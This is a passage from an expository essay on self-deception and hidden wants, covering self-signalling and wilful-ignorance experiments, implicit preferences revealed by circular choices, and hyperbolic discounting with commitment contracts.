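In the example, self-signalling keeps the nurse's want hidden by stopping her from acting on it when doing so would reveal it to her. She might still act on it when she would learn nothing about herself from the choice, for instance by enjoying a management course that her hospital required everyone to take. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec cite a study by Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch that fits this idea. Shoppers who chose from a mixture of virtuous foods, such as apples, and indulgent ones, such as cookies, paid relatively more for the virtuous ones. When all the options were indulgent,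 they paid relatively more for indulgent foods. A shopper who chooses cookies over steak, another indulgent food, learns little about her self-control.

The model doesn't explain why the nurse can't observe her ambition. Carruthers's view that people learn their wants by interpreting their own conduct would explain it. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec suggest an evolutionary reason, which is plausible but speculative. People have to reward themselves for progress towards distant goals, and they could cheat if they rewarded themselves for good feelings and intentions, so they do better to judge themselves by what they do, as an outside observer would.

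### An experiment on self-signalling

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec tested the model on 85 students at Princeton who were unfamiliar with Korean characters. Each student first classified 100 characters as more male-like or more female-like. Each answer that matched the majority view of an earlier group counted as correct and earned two cents. The students then saw the same characters in a different order. They guessed whether each one would be male-like or female-like before it appeared, and classified it again after seeing it. Correct guesses also earned two cents each.

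Suppose a student guessed "male" and then saw a character that looked female to her. Calling it male couldn't make her guess correct, and would probably lose her two cents, but it would let her feel that she had guessed right. The researchers varied how much this feeling mattered by offering a $40 bonus to the top three students in each group, for accurate classifications in one group and for accurate guesses in the other.

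Students changed their original classification more often when the change matched their guess than when the guess already agreed with the original. In the group whose bonus depended on classifications, the rates were 18.3% and 11.7% of trials. In the group whose bonus depended on guesses, they were 23.4% and 8.6%. If the guesses had no influence, the two rates in each group should have been about equal. The effect was also larger when the guesses were worth more. A guess might have made students notice features that fitted it, but that would not explain this difference between the groups.

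The 30 most biased students agreed with their own blind guesses 76% of the time, and the accuracy of their classifications fell from 66.2% to 62.8%. They agreed quickly but became no more confident when they did. Twenty moderately biased students agreed with their guesses 63% of the time and became more confident when they did. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec infer that the moderate group had fooled themselves, while the most biased students sensed that their success was too good to be true but still avoided admitting mistakes. However, the researchers didn't measure awareness, and the groups' average confidence did not differ significantly. The students were also misjudging characters on a screen, so the experiment supports the mechanism but doesn't show that anyone uses it to hide a want.

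Vague evidence makes self-signalling easier. In four experiments reported in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer (2010) asked people to track dots as quickly as they could and told them that speed was a sign of either high or low intelligence. People deceived themselves only when the feedback on their speed was vague rather than in exact figures. Most evidence about wants is vague. For example, the nurse can always blame a sleepless night after a colleague's promotion on too much coffee.

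### Choosing not to find out

People can also protect a flattering view of themselves by avoiding information about how their choices affect others. The best-known experiment on this is Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang's *Exploiting moral wiggle room* (2007). Students could take $6 and leave a stranger $1, or take $5 and leave the stranger $5, and 74% chose the equal split.

A second group saw only their own payments. They knew that the stranger's payments might be as before or might be swapped, in which case taking $6 would also be better for the stranger. They could click a button to find out which for free, but 44% didn't. When the payments were the same as in the first group, only 38% chose the equal split.

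*Ignorance by choice* (Vu et al., 2023) is a review that combines many such experiments, with 6,531 participants in total. When people could easily get the information or avoid it, 40% avoided it, and people overall made the generous choice 15.6 percentage points less often than when they received the information automatically. Those who chose to find out were more generous than those who were simply told, which suggests that some of the people who chose to know were already more inclined to be generous.

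The self-signalling model helps explain why people don't click. Someone who takes $6 after learning that the stranger will get $1 has good evidence that she is selfish. If she takes it without looking, the evidence is weaker, because she might have done no harm. But other people may also judge her less harshly if she didn't know, and some participants may just not have bothered to click. Vu and colleagues conclude that the results are consistent with people wanting an excuse that protects their self-image.

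These experiments don't show that people hide their wants from themselves. A participant who doesn't click lacks a fact about the stranger's payment, but she may know that she wants the $6. The philosopher Richard Holton argues that someone who ignores evidence and would admit to doing so is wilfully ignorant, not self-deceived. The participant would be deceiving herself if she falsely concluded that she didn't click because she was in a hurry, or that she would have shared the money had she known about the stranger's payment. The experiments record what people clicked and chose, so they don't show whether anyone drew such conclusions.

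### Which wants would stay hidden

If Mele is right, the nurse is most likely to overlook her ambition when she would hate to be ambitious, the evidence is ambiguous and a mistake would do her little harm. She would probably look at herself more carefully before turning down the last management job she is likely to be offered. She could also make the opposite mistake. Philosophers call it "twisted" self-deception when someone talks himself into an unwelcome belief, as a jealous husband may when he decides on little evidence that his wife is unfaithful. Mele suggests that such a man would rather suspect her wrongly than be made a fool of. A nurse who dreads becoming like her ambitious father might similarly credit herself with an ambition she doesn't have.

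If von Hippel and Trivers are right, what other people would think of the nurse's ambition matters more than what she thinks of it herself. She should be least aware of it among colleagues who dislike ambition and watch for signs of it. In a hospital where everyone openly competes for promotion, she would have little reason to hide it from herself, even if she were privately ashamed of it. If Hanson is also right, most of her colleagues may be making the same mistake about themselves, so they would have little reason to question her account.

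Self-signalling would give her a reason to hide her ambition even if nobody else cared. But she must be unsure whether she is ambitious, because she can't learn from her choices what she already knows. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec contrast this worried uncertainty with the untroubled ignorance Trivers had in mind. The same person can experience both. *Protesting too much*, a 2011 commentary by McKay, Mijović-Prelec and Prelec on von Hippel and Trivers, suggests that people may first deceive themselves in order to feel moral. If they succeed, they can then deceive others without guilt.

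Some wants stay hidden for other reasons. The cocaine users apparently had nothing to gain by misjudging which button they preferred. The psychologist George Ainslie's work on discounting suggests that a person may overlook a want because it is weak until what they want is close.

The explanations also differ over what might reveal the nurse's want. If she had deceived herself for the sake of her colleagues, a promise of confidentiality wouldn't be enough, because she would sincerely deny being ambitious even in private. She might gradually become aware of her ambition if her colleagues stopped disapproving of it. If she were self-signalling, the hospital could require every senior nurse to spend six months as a manager. She could then discover that she liked the job without having chosen it.

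## How a hidden want can show in choices

An ambitious nurse may turn down a manager's job but accept a teaching post that comes with a team to run. She can tell her colleagues, or herself, that she took it for the teaching. An observer could test for ambition by comparing whether she takes charge when only ambition would explain it and when she could give another reason. If she takes charge only when she has another reason to give, she may want to be in charge more than she admits.

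People seem to cite other reasons as cover for a hidden want. *Implicit Preferences Inferred from Choice* (Cunningham and de Quidt, 2016) describes a study in which people chose between two magazines, one with swimsuit photographs. When that magazine also had sports articles, people were more likely to say that sports coverage mattered to their choice.

### Choosing a film to avoid a person

In 1979 the psychologists Snyder, Kleck, Strenta and Mentzer used this kind of comparison to test whether people avoid sitting with a disabled person. Each participant chose one of two booths in which to watch a film. Someone was already sitting in each booth, and one of the two was in a wheelchair. For some participants, both booths showed the same film, so they had no obvious excuse for avoiding the disabled person. For others, the booths showed different films, so they could avoid the disabled person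 and claim to be choosing a film.

When the films were the same, 18 of 24 participants (75%) sat with the disabled person, compared with 8 of 24 (33%) when the films were different. Snyder and colleagues concluded that people had disguised their avoidance of the disabled person as a preference for one of the films.

Cunningham and de Quidt object that the proportion could fall even if nobody had anything to hide. Suppose everyone slightly preferred to sit with the disabled person but cared much more about the film. They would all choose the disabled person's booth when the films were the same. When the films were different, only about half would, because the researchers varied which film played in that booth.

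A fall to below half is harder to explain in this way. Suppose 75% of people would rather sit with the disabled person, whichever film is on. One of them might choose the other booth to see a film she likes, but if the films were swapped, that film would be showing in the disabled person's booth and she would sit there. Across the two pairings of films and booths, at least half of these people, or 37.5% of the whole group, should therefore sit with the disabled person when the films differ. That would be nine of the 24 people in the experiment, but only eight did so. Cunningham and de Quidt agree that the results are inconsistent on this assumption, but they doubt that the difference is statistically significant.

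They also show that a group of consistent people could produce exactly these percentages if half of them wanted to sit with the disabled person for one film but not for the other. That would be an odd taste, and a wish to avoid the disabled person is a more natural explanation. But the sample was too small to establish that wish, because if people had been choosing only between films, eight or fewer of the 24 would have sat with the disabled person about one time in thirteen.

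### Choices that no single ranking fits

One person's choices can be better evidence than the proportions in two groups. Cunningham and de Quidt, who are economists, give the example of a hiring manager choosing between pairs of candidates:

| Woman | Man | The manager chooses |
|---|---|---|
| MBA | MBA | the woman |
| PhD | PhD | the woman |
| PhD | MBA | the man |
| MBA | PhD | the man |

If each choice revealed a preference in the ordinary way, her preferences would run in a circle:

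> woman with MBA ≻ man with MBA ≻ woman with PhD ≻ man with PhD ≻ woman with MBA

No single ranking can produce these choices. Any ranking of the four candidates would put at least one at the top, but the manager rejects each of them in favour of another.

The choices do make sense if she has two attitudes to the candidates' sex. When a man and a woman have the same qualification, her choice reveals a lot about her attitude to men and women, and she chooses the woman. When their qualifications differ, her choice reveals less, because she might be choosing based on qualifications. Cunningham and de Quidt call the preference she shows in the more revealing choices her *explicit preference*, and the one that emerges in the less revealing choices her *implicit preference*. *Implicit Preferences* (Cunningham and de Quidt, 2022), a later version of the theory, defines an implicit preference for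 an attribute as one that has more influence the more the attribute is mixed with others. The paper calls this mixing "dilution".

In the later version, a candidate's value is the sum of a fixed explicit part and an implicit part that depends on the comparison. Suppose the manager's explicit value is 4 points for any woman and 0 for any man, and she values the two degrees equally. Her implicit preference raises the man's value and lowers the woman's by the same amount, say 1 point when only their sex differs and 3 points when their degrees differ too.

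| Comparison | Woman's value | Man's value | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same degree | 4 − 1 = 3 | 0 + 1 = 1 | the woman |
| Different degrees | 4 − 3 = 1 | 0 + 3 = 3 | the man |

An implicit preference in this sense is defined only by a pattern of choices, so it need not be a hidden want. The manager may know that she prefers men.

An observer needs all four choices to be sure which attribute the implicit preference is for. Suppose the observer sees only that a manager prefers a woman with a PhD to a man with a PhD, the man with the PhD to a woman with an MBA, and the woman with the MBA to the woman with the PhD. These choices also form a cycle, but they could come from an implicit preference for men, for PhDs or for both. In the four-choice example, the manager chooses the man with the MBA in one mixed comparison and the man with the PhD in the other, so an implicit preference for one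 of the degrees can't explain both choices.

Some other circles would count against the theory. Suppose a manager prefers women among the MBAs but men among the PhDs, and prefers MBAs among the men but PhDs among the women. Her choices form a circle, but the candidates in each pair differ only in gender or only in degree. No comparison is more diluted than another, so an implicit preference can't explain the circle.

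The method can also miss an implicit preference. A manager who strongly prefers MBAs will choose the candidate with the MBA whenever the degrees differ, even if she also favours men. Cunningham and de Quidt suggest making the candidates more evenly matched, for example by giving those with PhDs five years' experience and those with MBAs only one.

Ratings can reveal smaller effects than choices can, because an implicit preference may change an option's rating without changing which option a person chooses. Cunningham and de Quidt imagine a judge who gives a black and a white defendant equal sentences when he sentences them together, but gives long sentences to two black defendants sentenced together and short ones to two white defendants sentenced together. This pattern would reveal an implicit preference for white defendants. A judge who considered each defendant separately would not show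 the pattern, even if he were biased.

Data from an experiment by Christine Exley fit the theory. She asked people to value gambles that paid either themselves or a charity, after first finding the sum for the charity that each participant considered as good as $10 for themselves. Participants valued a gamble for the charity less when they compared it with money for themselves than with money for the charity. They valued a gamble for themselves more when they compared it with money for the charity than with money for themselves. They seem to have used risk as an excuse to keep the money. These answers contradict one another only if one assumes, for example, that a participant who is indifferent between the two full sums is also indifferent between 90% of each. Cunningham and de Quidt make an assumption like this, which seems reasonable, and find an implicit preference for paying oneself.

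### Circles with nothing behind them

People also contradict themselves through carelessness. *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani, 2024) points out that circular choices are little threat to the standard theory if they come only from noisy decisions. A researcher could check for noise by having the manager make each choice several times, with other questions in between. If she didn't care about the candidates' sex and chose carelessly, she should favour men when the degrees match and women when they differ about as often as she favours women when the degrees match and men when they differ. Lichtenstein and Slovic reasoned the same way about their students' gambles.

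People can regularly choose in circles without a hidden motive. In *Predictably intransitive preferences*, Butler and Pogrebna (2018) designed simple lotteries that might lead people to do this. Circles could be the most common pattern in people's choices, even after the researchers considered explanations based on noise. For example, three lotteries might each have three equally likely prizes: A pays $2, $4 or $9, B pays $1, $6 or $8, and C pays $3, $5 or $7. A is more likely than not to pay more than B, B to pay more than C, and C to pay more than A. Someone who always takes the lottery that will probably pay more will therefore choose in a circle without any hidden motive. Such circles may not be widespread, since *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that several theories predict circular choices that have failed to appear in experiments. A circle is therefore evidence of an implicit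 preference only if the person's choices reverse when the attribute is mixed with others.

Inattention could make the manager care less about the candidates' sex when she also has to compare their degrees. This might weaken her preference for women but wouldn't turn it into a preference for men. Cunningham and de Quidt looked for a model of inattention that would produce such a reversal and didn't find one.

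A manager might also judge a university by the race of the applicants who attended it. Suppose she has never heard of two universities but believes that white applicants usually attend better ones. She might choose a white applicant from one over a black applicant from the other because she infers that the white applicant's university is better, even if she prefers black applicants when both went to the same university. The researcher could rule this out by telling her how good the universities are, or by using qualifications she already knows well.

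When each person chooses only once, a group can seem to choose in a circle even if everyone in it is consistent. Suppose a third of a group ranks three options A, B, C, another third ranks them B, C, A, and the rest rank them C, A, B. Two-thirds of the group then prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. A circle of three options is evidence that some individuals are inconsistent only if the average majority is larger than two-thirds. For a circle of four, it must be larger than three-quarters. In the film experiment, the average was 71%.

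### Predicting choices in other circumstances

The hiring test changes which candidates the manager compares, but an observer could also change what she knows or what she expects of other people. The researcher Jessica Taylor argues that a claim about someone's actual values should predict what they would do in substantially different circumstances, as well as what they do now. This makes revealed preference conditional, because it concerns what a person would choose if their situation were different. In Slee's story of the man in the well, the claim that the man wants to give away a million dollars fits his choice, but it wrongly predicts that he would pay if he were safely at the top.

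Suppose an observer claims that the manager really prefers men but chooses women in direct comparisons to please her colleagues. If so, she should openly favour men at a firm where nobody would object. If she instead favours men only because she believes they stay longer in the job, she should stop when she sees figures showing that they don't. Both claims might fit her present choices, but they predict different behaviour at such a firm and after she has seen the figures.

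Taylor contrasts this approach with asking what a person would want if she were much better informed, which wouldn't predict what real people do when they learn a little more. Taylor's own approach is also difficult, because predicting the manager's choices requires assumptions about what the manager believes and notices. If the manager still favours men after seeing the figures, she may value men for themselves, or she may not have believed the figures.

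### Hidden from others or from herself

Even if noise, inattention and inference can't explain the manager's choices, those choices don't show whether she is hiding her preference from anyone. She may simply be following a rule, such as "never appoint a man over an equally qualified woman", and openly admit that she would otherwise choose men. Such a rule could make her earlier choices constrain her later ones. If she has already chosen a man with a PhD over a woman with an MBA, she can't then choose a man with an MBA over the man with the PhD, because that would imply ranking the man with the MBA above the woman with the MBA, which the rule forbids. Reversing the order of the earlier choices could therefore change what she does later, whereas the order shouldn't matter if she were unaware of her preference.

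She may instead know that she prefers men and hide it from her colleagues, or she may choose women in direct comparisons so that she can think of herself as fair, as in the self-signalling model. Or she may not know that she favours men. Cunningham (2017), in *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)*, compares this last possibility to a blind man with a guide dog. The man knows that a crossing light is broken and changes colour at random, but the dog doesn't know this and pulls him forward when the light turns green. He can't ignore the dog, because it also sees the traffic, and he can't tell how much of the pull comes from the light. The manager may likewise have a good feeling about a man with a PhD and be unable to tell how much of it comes from his sex. When he and a woman have the same degree, she can tell that the feeling comes from his sex and discount it.

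Cunningham and de Quidt suggest ways to distinguish hiding a preference from being unaware of it. Applying their reasoning to the case in which the manager is her own audience gives these predictions:

| Explanation | If nobody else will see her choice | If her choice is more likely to take effect | After a direct comparison between a man and a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hides the preference from others | She favours men more openly | She favours men more openly | She still favours men when the degrees differ |
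| She hides it from herself | No change | She favours men more openly | She still favours men when the degrees differ |
| She is unaware of it and has no motive to hide it | No change | No change | She stops favouring men |

When a choice is more likely to take effect, a person cares more about the result relative to what the choice would imply about her. If she is merely unaware of her preference, a direct comparison helps her see which option she prefers. But if she has a motive for not knowing, she can find another excuse the next time the degrees differ.

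The simplest way to find out whether people are hiding something from others is to give them privacy, but adding chance to their answers doesn't always achieve this. In one method, people secretly toss a coin and answer "yes" if it lands heads or if they did something embarrassing, so a "yes" doesn't reveal whether they did it. When Leslie John and colleagues used this method to ask people whether they had cheated on a test, fewer people admitted it than when asked directly. The researchers suspect that some people answered "no" even when the coin landed heads. Adding chance after the person has chosen works better. Dana, Weber and Kuang did this in another experiment on sharing money. When chance might override participants' decisions and the recipient would see only the result, participants tended to choose more selfishly, which suggests that they had been hiding some selfishness from the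 recipient.

Cunningham also suggests asking people how their judgment would change if one detail were different, such as the name of a painting's artist. If that detail influences them unconsciously, they should answer badly. The hiring manager could privately predict her own choices between pairs of candidates and earn money for being right. If she has been hiding her preference only from her colleagues, she should predict that she will favour men when the degrees differ. If she predicts that sex will make no difference and then favours men, she is probably wrong about herself, although we can't tell from her predictions whether she has a motive for the mistake.

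Cunningham and de Quidt find it puzzling that people who often make decisions about men and women would remain unaware of their biases, since direct comparisons ought to reveal them. A manager who has compared hundreds of equally qualified men and women has had many chances to notice which she prefers. If she still can't predict that she will favour men when the candidates' degrees differ, she may have a motive for not noticing.

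## Discounting, and wants that change as the moment comes near

The hiring manager reversed her ranking of men and women when their degrees changed, but people can also reverse a ranking when the options stay the same and only the wait gets shorter. On Sunday evening a smoker may sincerely rank a week without cigarettes above a week with them, and then buy a pack on Monday morning. How much she wants a cigarette may depend on how far off it is, so she need not have been lying on Sunday or hiding anything from herself.

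Economists describe this dependence with a *discount function*, which gives the weight an agent puts now on a reward that comes after a given delay. To value a plan, the agent multiplies each reward by its weight and adds up the results. The two best-known discount functions are:

> Exponential: *d*(*t*) = *γ*ᵗ, with *γ* between 0 and 1
> Hyperbolic: *d*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *kt*), with *k* greater than 0

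Here *t* is the delay, and *γ* and *k* set how impatient the agent is. An exponential discounter with *γ* = 0.9 reduces a reward's weight by a tenth for each extra day of waiting, whether that day is tomorrow or a year away. A hyperbolic discounter with *k* = 1 reduces it by half for the first day but by only a twelfth for the eleventh. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) cites extensive research suggesting that people and other animals are closer to hyperbolic discounters.

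The blog post *Time consistency and stationarity* discusses someone who might take $100 today over $105 tomorrow, yet prefer $105 in eleven days to $100 in ten. Hyperbolic discounting with *k* = 0.08 produces both preferences. Tomorrow's $105 is worth about $97 to her now, so she takes the $100. From ten days away, the $100 is worth $55.56 and the $105 is worth $55.85, so she prefers the $105. If her weights still depend only on the delay when day ten arrives, she will then take the $100. This switch from the larger, later reward to the smaller, sooner one as it gets near is called a *reversal over time*. Asking her both questions today shows only how she weights delays, so a researcher has to ask again on day ten to see whether she reverses.

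In 1955 the economist Robert Strotz found that, if a person's tastes and information stay the same, only exponential discounting guarantees that she will keep to a plan she is free to reconsider. For example, the hyperbolic discounter with *k* = 1 might have a choice between 10 points on one day and 15 points the day after. Ten days before the 10 points are available, they are worth 0.91 to her and the 15 are worth 1.25, so she plans to wait. Once the 10 points are available, the 15 are worth only 7.5 to her, so she takes the 10. Some pair of rewards will produce a reversal like this unless every day of waiting cuts a reward's weight by the same proportion, as exponential discounting does.

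Consistent people can still be very impatient. An exponential discounter with *γ* = 0.1 cares little about her health next year. She may smoke every day, but on Sunday she will already plan to smoke on Monday. Impatience alone therefore doesn't explain why the smoker goes back on her plan.

### Joining a gym

Skalse and Abate illustrate a reversal with an agent who can join a gym, then exercise, then enjoy the benefits. She can go home instead of joining or instead of exercising, and going home is worth 0. She discounts hyperbolically with *k* = 1.

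| Step | Reward | Value before joining | Value after joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Join | −1 | −1 | already paid |
| Exercise | −16 | −16 × 1/2 = −8 | −16 |
| Enjoy the benefits | 30 | 30 × 1/3 = 10 | 30 × 1/2 = 15 |
| Total | | 1 | −1 |

Before she joins, the plan is worth 1, so it is better than going home. Once she has joined, exercising is worth −1, so going home is better. Her preference changed only because she is one step closer to the exercise, since her rewards are the same and she has learned nothing new.

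Her choice depends on how she deals with this change. A *naive* agent doesn't foresee it, so she joins intending to exercise, then goes home and gets nothing for what she paid. A *sophisticated* agent foresees that she would go home, which would make joining a loss of 1, so she doesn't join. A *resolute* agent joins and sticks to her plan to exercise, even though going home looks better to her once she is at the gym.

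All three agents have the same discount function and the same *reward function*, the rule that assigns a number to each outcome or action and represents what an agent wants. An observer might still conclude that the sophisticated agent doesn't care about fitness and that the naive one just likes having a membership. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited observation of such agents can leave their reward functions uncertain.

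With exponential discounting, the three would behave alike. If an exponential discounter finds it worthwhile to join, the later steps must be worth more to her than the fee. They will still be worth taking when she reaches them, so she will never join and then go home.

The sophisticated agent has a reason to restrict her own choices. Suppose the gym offers to charge her 2 points if she joins and doesn't exercise. Once at the gym, she would exercise, because exercising would be worth −1 to her and going home −2. She should accept the offer, because it makes joining worth 1 to her again. Economists call this a *commitment contract*, an agreement that removes one of a person's future options or attaches a penalty to it. The resolute agent doesn't need one, and the naive agent wrongly believes that she doesn't either.

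A penalty of half a point would be worse than useless, since the agent would still go home and lose the half point too. This may have happened to many of the savers in *When Commitment Fails*, a field experiment that offered low-income people a savings account with regular instalments. Customers chose their own savings plan and penalty for defaulting. The accounts increased bank savings considerably on average, but 55% of clients defaulted and lost money, possibly because they chose penalties that were too small. A fully sophisticated saver would not have made this mistake, so they may have been only partly aware of how they would behave.

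### Choices made ahead and on the spot

In 1998 Daniel Read and Barbara van Leeuwen found the kind of reversal that hyperbolic discounting predicts. They asked people to choose a snack a week in advance, and about 50% chose a healthy one, according to *Dynamic Preference “Reversals” and Time Inconsistency* (Strack and Taubinsky, 2021). When the day came, the researchers unexpectedly let everyone choose again, and only about 20% chose a healthy snack.

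Delay can also matter over a few minutes. The lecture slides *Time Preferences* describe an experiment in which thirsty people chose between some juice and twice as much juice five minutes later. When they could have the smaller drink immediately, 60% took it, but only 30% did when the choice was between the smaller drink in 20 minutes and the larger one in 25. This is evidence that people give special weight to immediate rewards, but it doesn't show anyone abandoning a plan.

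Gym members often behave like the naive agent. In *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006) studied 7,752 members of three American health clubs over three years. Those who chose a flat fee of more than $70 a month went 4.3 times a month on average. They paid more than $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass cost $10 a visit, and missed out on average savings of $600 over their membership. But the attendance records don't show what members were thinking when they joined. A sophisticated member might choose a flat fee to encourage herself to go, because she then pays nothing extra for each visit.

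In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, an experiment with 1,248 gym members, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) asked members how often they expected to go over the next four weeks. They predicted an average of 11.5 visits and made 7.2. Members predicted 17.7 visits if they were paid $7 for each one, but those who received this payment made 13.3. These errors suggest that people are partly naive, although they may also forget how busy they will be.

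But the members seem to have suspected that they would go less than they wanted to. If a member expects to visit the gym 13 times, an offer of $1 a visit should be worth about $13 to her. On average, members expected to earn $12.92 from this offer but valued it at $18.30, probably because they wanted the extra encouragement to exercise. Some may also have felt they ought to want it. When Carrera and colleagues based their estimate on larger payments to reduce the effect of that feeling, they still found that members would pay about $1.78 for each extra visit they could get themselves to make.

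Carrera and colleagues also estimated how strongly members favoured the present, using a simplified formula called *quasi-hyperbolic discounting*. An agent who discounts this way multiplies the value of everything in the future by an extra factor, *β*. If *β* is 1, she gives the present no special weight, and if it is 0.5, she halves the value of everything that isn't immediate. A *β* below 1 is called *present bias*. They estimated that members had an average *β* of 0.55 but believed it was 0.84, so members were aware of only about a third of their bias.

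Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022), in *Digital Addiction*, found signs of present bias in how people use their phones. In a randomised experiment, people who could set limits on their future screen time used their phones substantially less. Temporary payments for using social media less also had lasting effects, which suggests that using it is a habit. By fitting a model to the results, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use, though this figure depends on the model's assumptions. People's choice to set limits is more direct evidence, because someone happy with how much she will use her phone tomorrow has no reason to restrict her use. In a 2026 policy brief on the experiment, Allcott and colleagues recommend helping users follow their long-run preferences, which assumes that those preferences deserve priority.

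### Finding an exception to one's own rule

George Ainslie uses hyperbolic discounting to explain self-deception. He describes a conflict between a person's long-range interests, such as staying fit, and short-range interests, such as an evening on the sofa. The short-range interest is strong only when the sofa is near. While it is still weak, the person can make a rule for herself, such as going to the gym every Monday.

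Nobody else enforces this rule, but in Ainslie's view she can keep it if she treats each choice as a sign of what she will do in similar cases later. In the gym example, when she is at the gym, exercising today is worth −1 to her. A second session that starts one step later is worth −16 × 1/2 + 30 × 1/3 = 2 to her now. If she believes that skipping today's session means she will skip the next one too, she compares 1 for doing both with 0 for doing neither, so she exercises.

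The rule fails if she can persuade herself that today is an exception, perhaps because her knee feels a little sore or it is her birthday. If skipping today is no evidence of what she will do next time, today's session is again worth only −1, and she goes home. She therefore has a motive to believe in the exception whether or not it is justified.

Ainslie thinks people also make rules for testing their beliefs, because a false belief can be pleasant at first and harmful later. A dieter might resolve to weigh herself every Monday, then skip it after a week of large dinners on the grounds that her scales have been unreliable lately. Ainslie regards self-deception as this kind of rule-breaking. It resembles deceiving another person, but it comes from a conflict between one person's interests at different times.

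This account doesn't require part of the dieter's mind to know her weight and hide it from the rest. It also adds to Mele's view that desires bias how people treat evidence, by predicting when the bias will be strongest. The dieter should find her excuse most convincing just before she would have to step on the scales, and less convincing the day before. The smoker could also overlook her want for Monday's cigarette without deceiving herself, because that want is still faint on Sunday evening.

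People may also make excuses well before they are tempted. Kopylov and Noor (2009), in *Self-Deception and Choice*, model someone who chooses where to eat and later what to order. Suppose a dieter could go to a salad bar, a burger stand, or a café that sells both. She can't easily justify the burger stand, but she can tell herself that the café sells salads, go there, and order a burger. If she knows this about herself, she may prefer choosing between the salad bar and the burger stand to choosing between the salad bar and the café.

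This would be a strange preference for someone who didn't need an excuse. If she would order a burger at the café anyway, the café would be no better or worse for her than the burger stand. A researcher could therefore look for this preference as a sign of self-deception. But Kopylov and Noor's work is purely mathematical and provides no evidence that people have this preference.

### Patient people with poor foresight

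A reversal can occur without impatience. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that someone who cares equally about the present and the future could act like a naive hyperbolic discounter because she predicts poorly how much future events will be worth to her. She estimates their value by imagining them. The further away an event is, the less accurately she can imagine it, so she sensibly relies more on what such events are usually like.

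In their main example, the variance of her errors grows in proportion to the delay *t*. Her average estimate is then:

> estimated value = *μ* + *D*(*t*) × (true value − *μ*), where *D*(*t*) = 1/(1 + *αt*)

Here *μ* is the average value of events of this kind, and *α* is the variance that each step of delay adds to her errors, divided by the variance in the true values of such events. If *μ* is 0, her estimate is the true value multiplied by 1/(1 + *αt*), which is the formula for hyperbolic discounting. Gabaix and Laibson call this *as-if discounting*.

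If *α* is 1 and *μ* is 0, a patient gym member will on average make the same choices as the naive agent. Once she has joined, she knows that the effort of exercising amounts to 16, but she typically estimates the benefit at 15 instead of 30, so she goes home. This is a mistake by her own standards, because she doesn't discount the future and exercising would have left her better off by 14. She would welcome better information about the benefits, but not a commitment contract, because she expects to judge the options better when the time comes.

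Several findings suggest that poor foresight makes people and animals less patient. In an abstract computer task, monkeys acted as if rewards lost 10% of their value every second, but they discounted very little in a similar task designed to resemble foraging. In another experiment, people who had an hour to think before dividing work between the present and the future chose more patiently. When researchers explained to older American workers how delaying retirement would increase their Social Security payments, the share working a year later rose by four percentage points.

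Gabaix and Laibson say that poor foresight exists alongside ordinary discounting and present bias. Poor foresight is least convincing as an explanation of familiar temptations. Someone who has smoked every morning for twenty years knows what the next cigarette will be like, though she may still underestimate the harm if she has never had a serious illness.

Poor foresight differs from discounting in a way that would be easy to test. Discounting makes every future pleasure look smaller, but poor foresight makes it look more like the average. Suppose visits to Philadelphia are worth 1 on average, but a visit in January is worth only 1/2. With poor foresight, a January visit will look better the further away it is. People who agree months ahead to a dull trip may be overvaluing it in this way, which discounting could not explain.

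### Learning something in the meantime

The people who changed their snacks may simply have learned how hungry they were. Strack and Taubinsky show that such learning could produce the results even if everyone planned sensibly and had consistent preferences.

In their example, each person has a 20% chance of feeling so full on the day that the healthy snack is better for her by 5 points. Otherwise the unhealthy snack is better by 1 point. If she doesn't know how she will feel, she should choose the healthy snack in advance, because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1. Suppose that 38% of people don't know how they will feel and the other 62% do. Everyone in the first group and a fifth of the second choose the healthy snack in advance, which is about 50% of people. On the day, only 20% of people feel full and choose the healthy snack. About 30% have switched to the unhealthy one, and nobody has switched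 the other way.

The example is rather contrived, but it is a counterexample to the common argument that random events would make people switch in both directions about equally often. Random events cause all the switches in the example, and every switch goes the same way.

Strack and Taubinsky also prove, more generally, that when people choose between two snacks, their choices rule out consistent preferences only if everyone who preferred one snack in advance prefers the other on the day. They know of no study of revised choices that has found such a complete reversal.

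Estimates of *β* have the same problem. Suppose people plan to divide a job equally between two dates, but when the first date arrives they do only 45% of it on average. The usual assumptions give a *β* of 0.67 or 0.82, depending on how quickly the work becomes more unpleasant. With other assumptions about what people learned in the meantime, the same data fit values from 0.15 to 8.17, the highest of which would mean that people strongly favour the future.

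Evidence also suggests that changing circumstances matter. In a study that tested people's food choices twice, their tendency to switch to unhealthy food in the first test was only weakly correlated with their tendency to do so in the second. Strack and Taubinsky calculate that stable differences between people explain just 4% to 11% of the variation in how participants revised their choices.

### Signing commitment contracts by mistake

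Economists have often taken demand for commitment contracts as evidence that people have present bias and know it. Someone who expects to learn more before she chooses should want to keep her options open, so if she pays to give up an option, she presumably expects to be tempted by it.

Carrera and colleagues found that gym members also choose such contracts for other reasons. Members could have either a guaranteed $80 or $80 only if they made enough visits over four weeks. The second option could never pay more, but 64% chose it when it required 8 visits, 49% when it required 12, and 32% when it required 16.

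The researchers also offered members $80 for making *fewer* than 8, 12 or 16 visits, and between 27% and 34% chose these contracts over a guaranteed $80. Nearly half of those who chose a contract for more visits also chose the opposite one. It makes no sense to commit both to going at least 12 times and to going at most 11.

The members had not simply misread the questions, since those who expected to make many visits said they were likely to meet the targets for more visits and unlikely to stay within the limits for fewer. Carrera and colleagues suggest that people are bad at valuing such contracts or feel some pressure to accept them.

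Making members more aware of their habits also reduced demand for the contracts. Some members saw a graph of their past visits and learned that earlier participants had overestimated how often they would go. Their forecasts became more realistic, but they were 8 percentage points less likely to sign a contract for more visits. This is reasonable, since someone who knows she often misses the gym also knows she could lose the $80. About 35% of those who chose a contract failed to meet its target.

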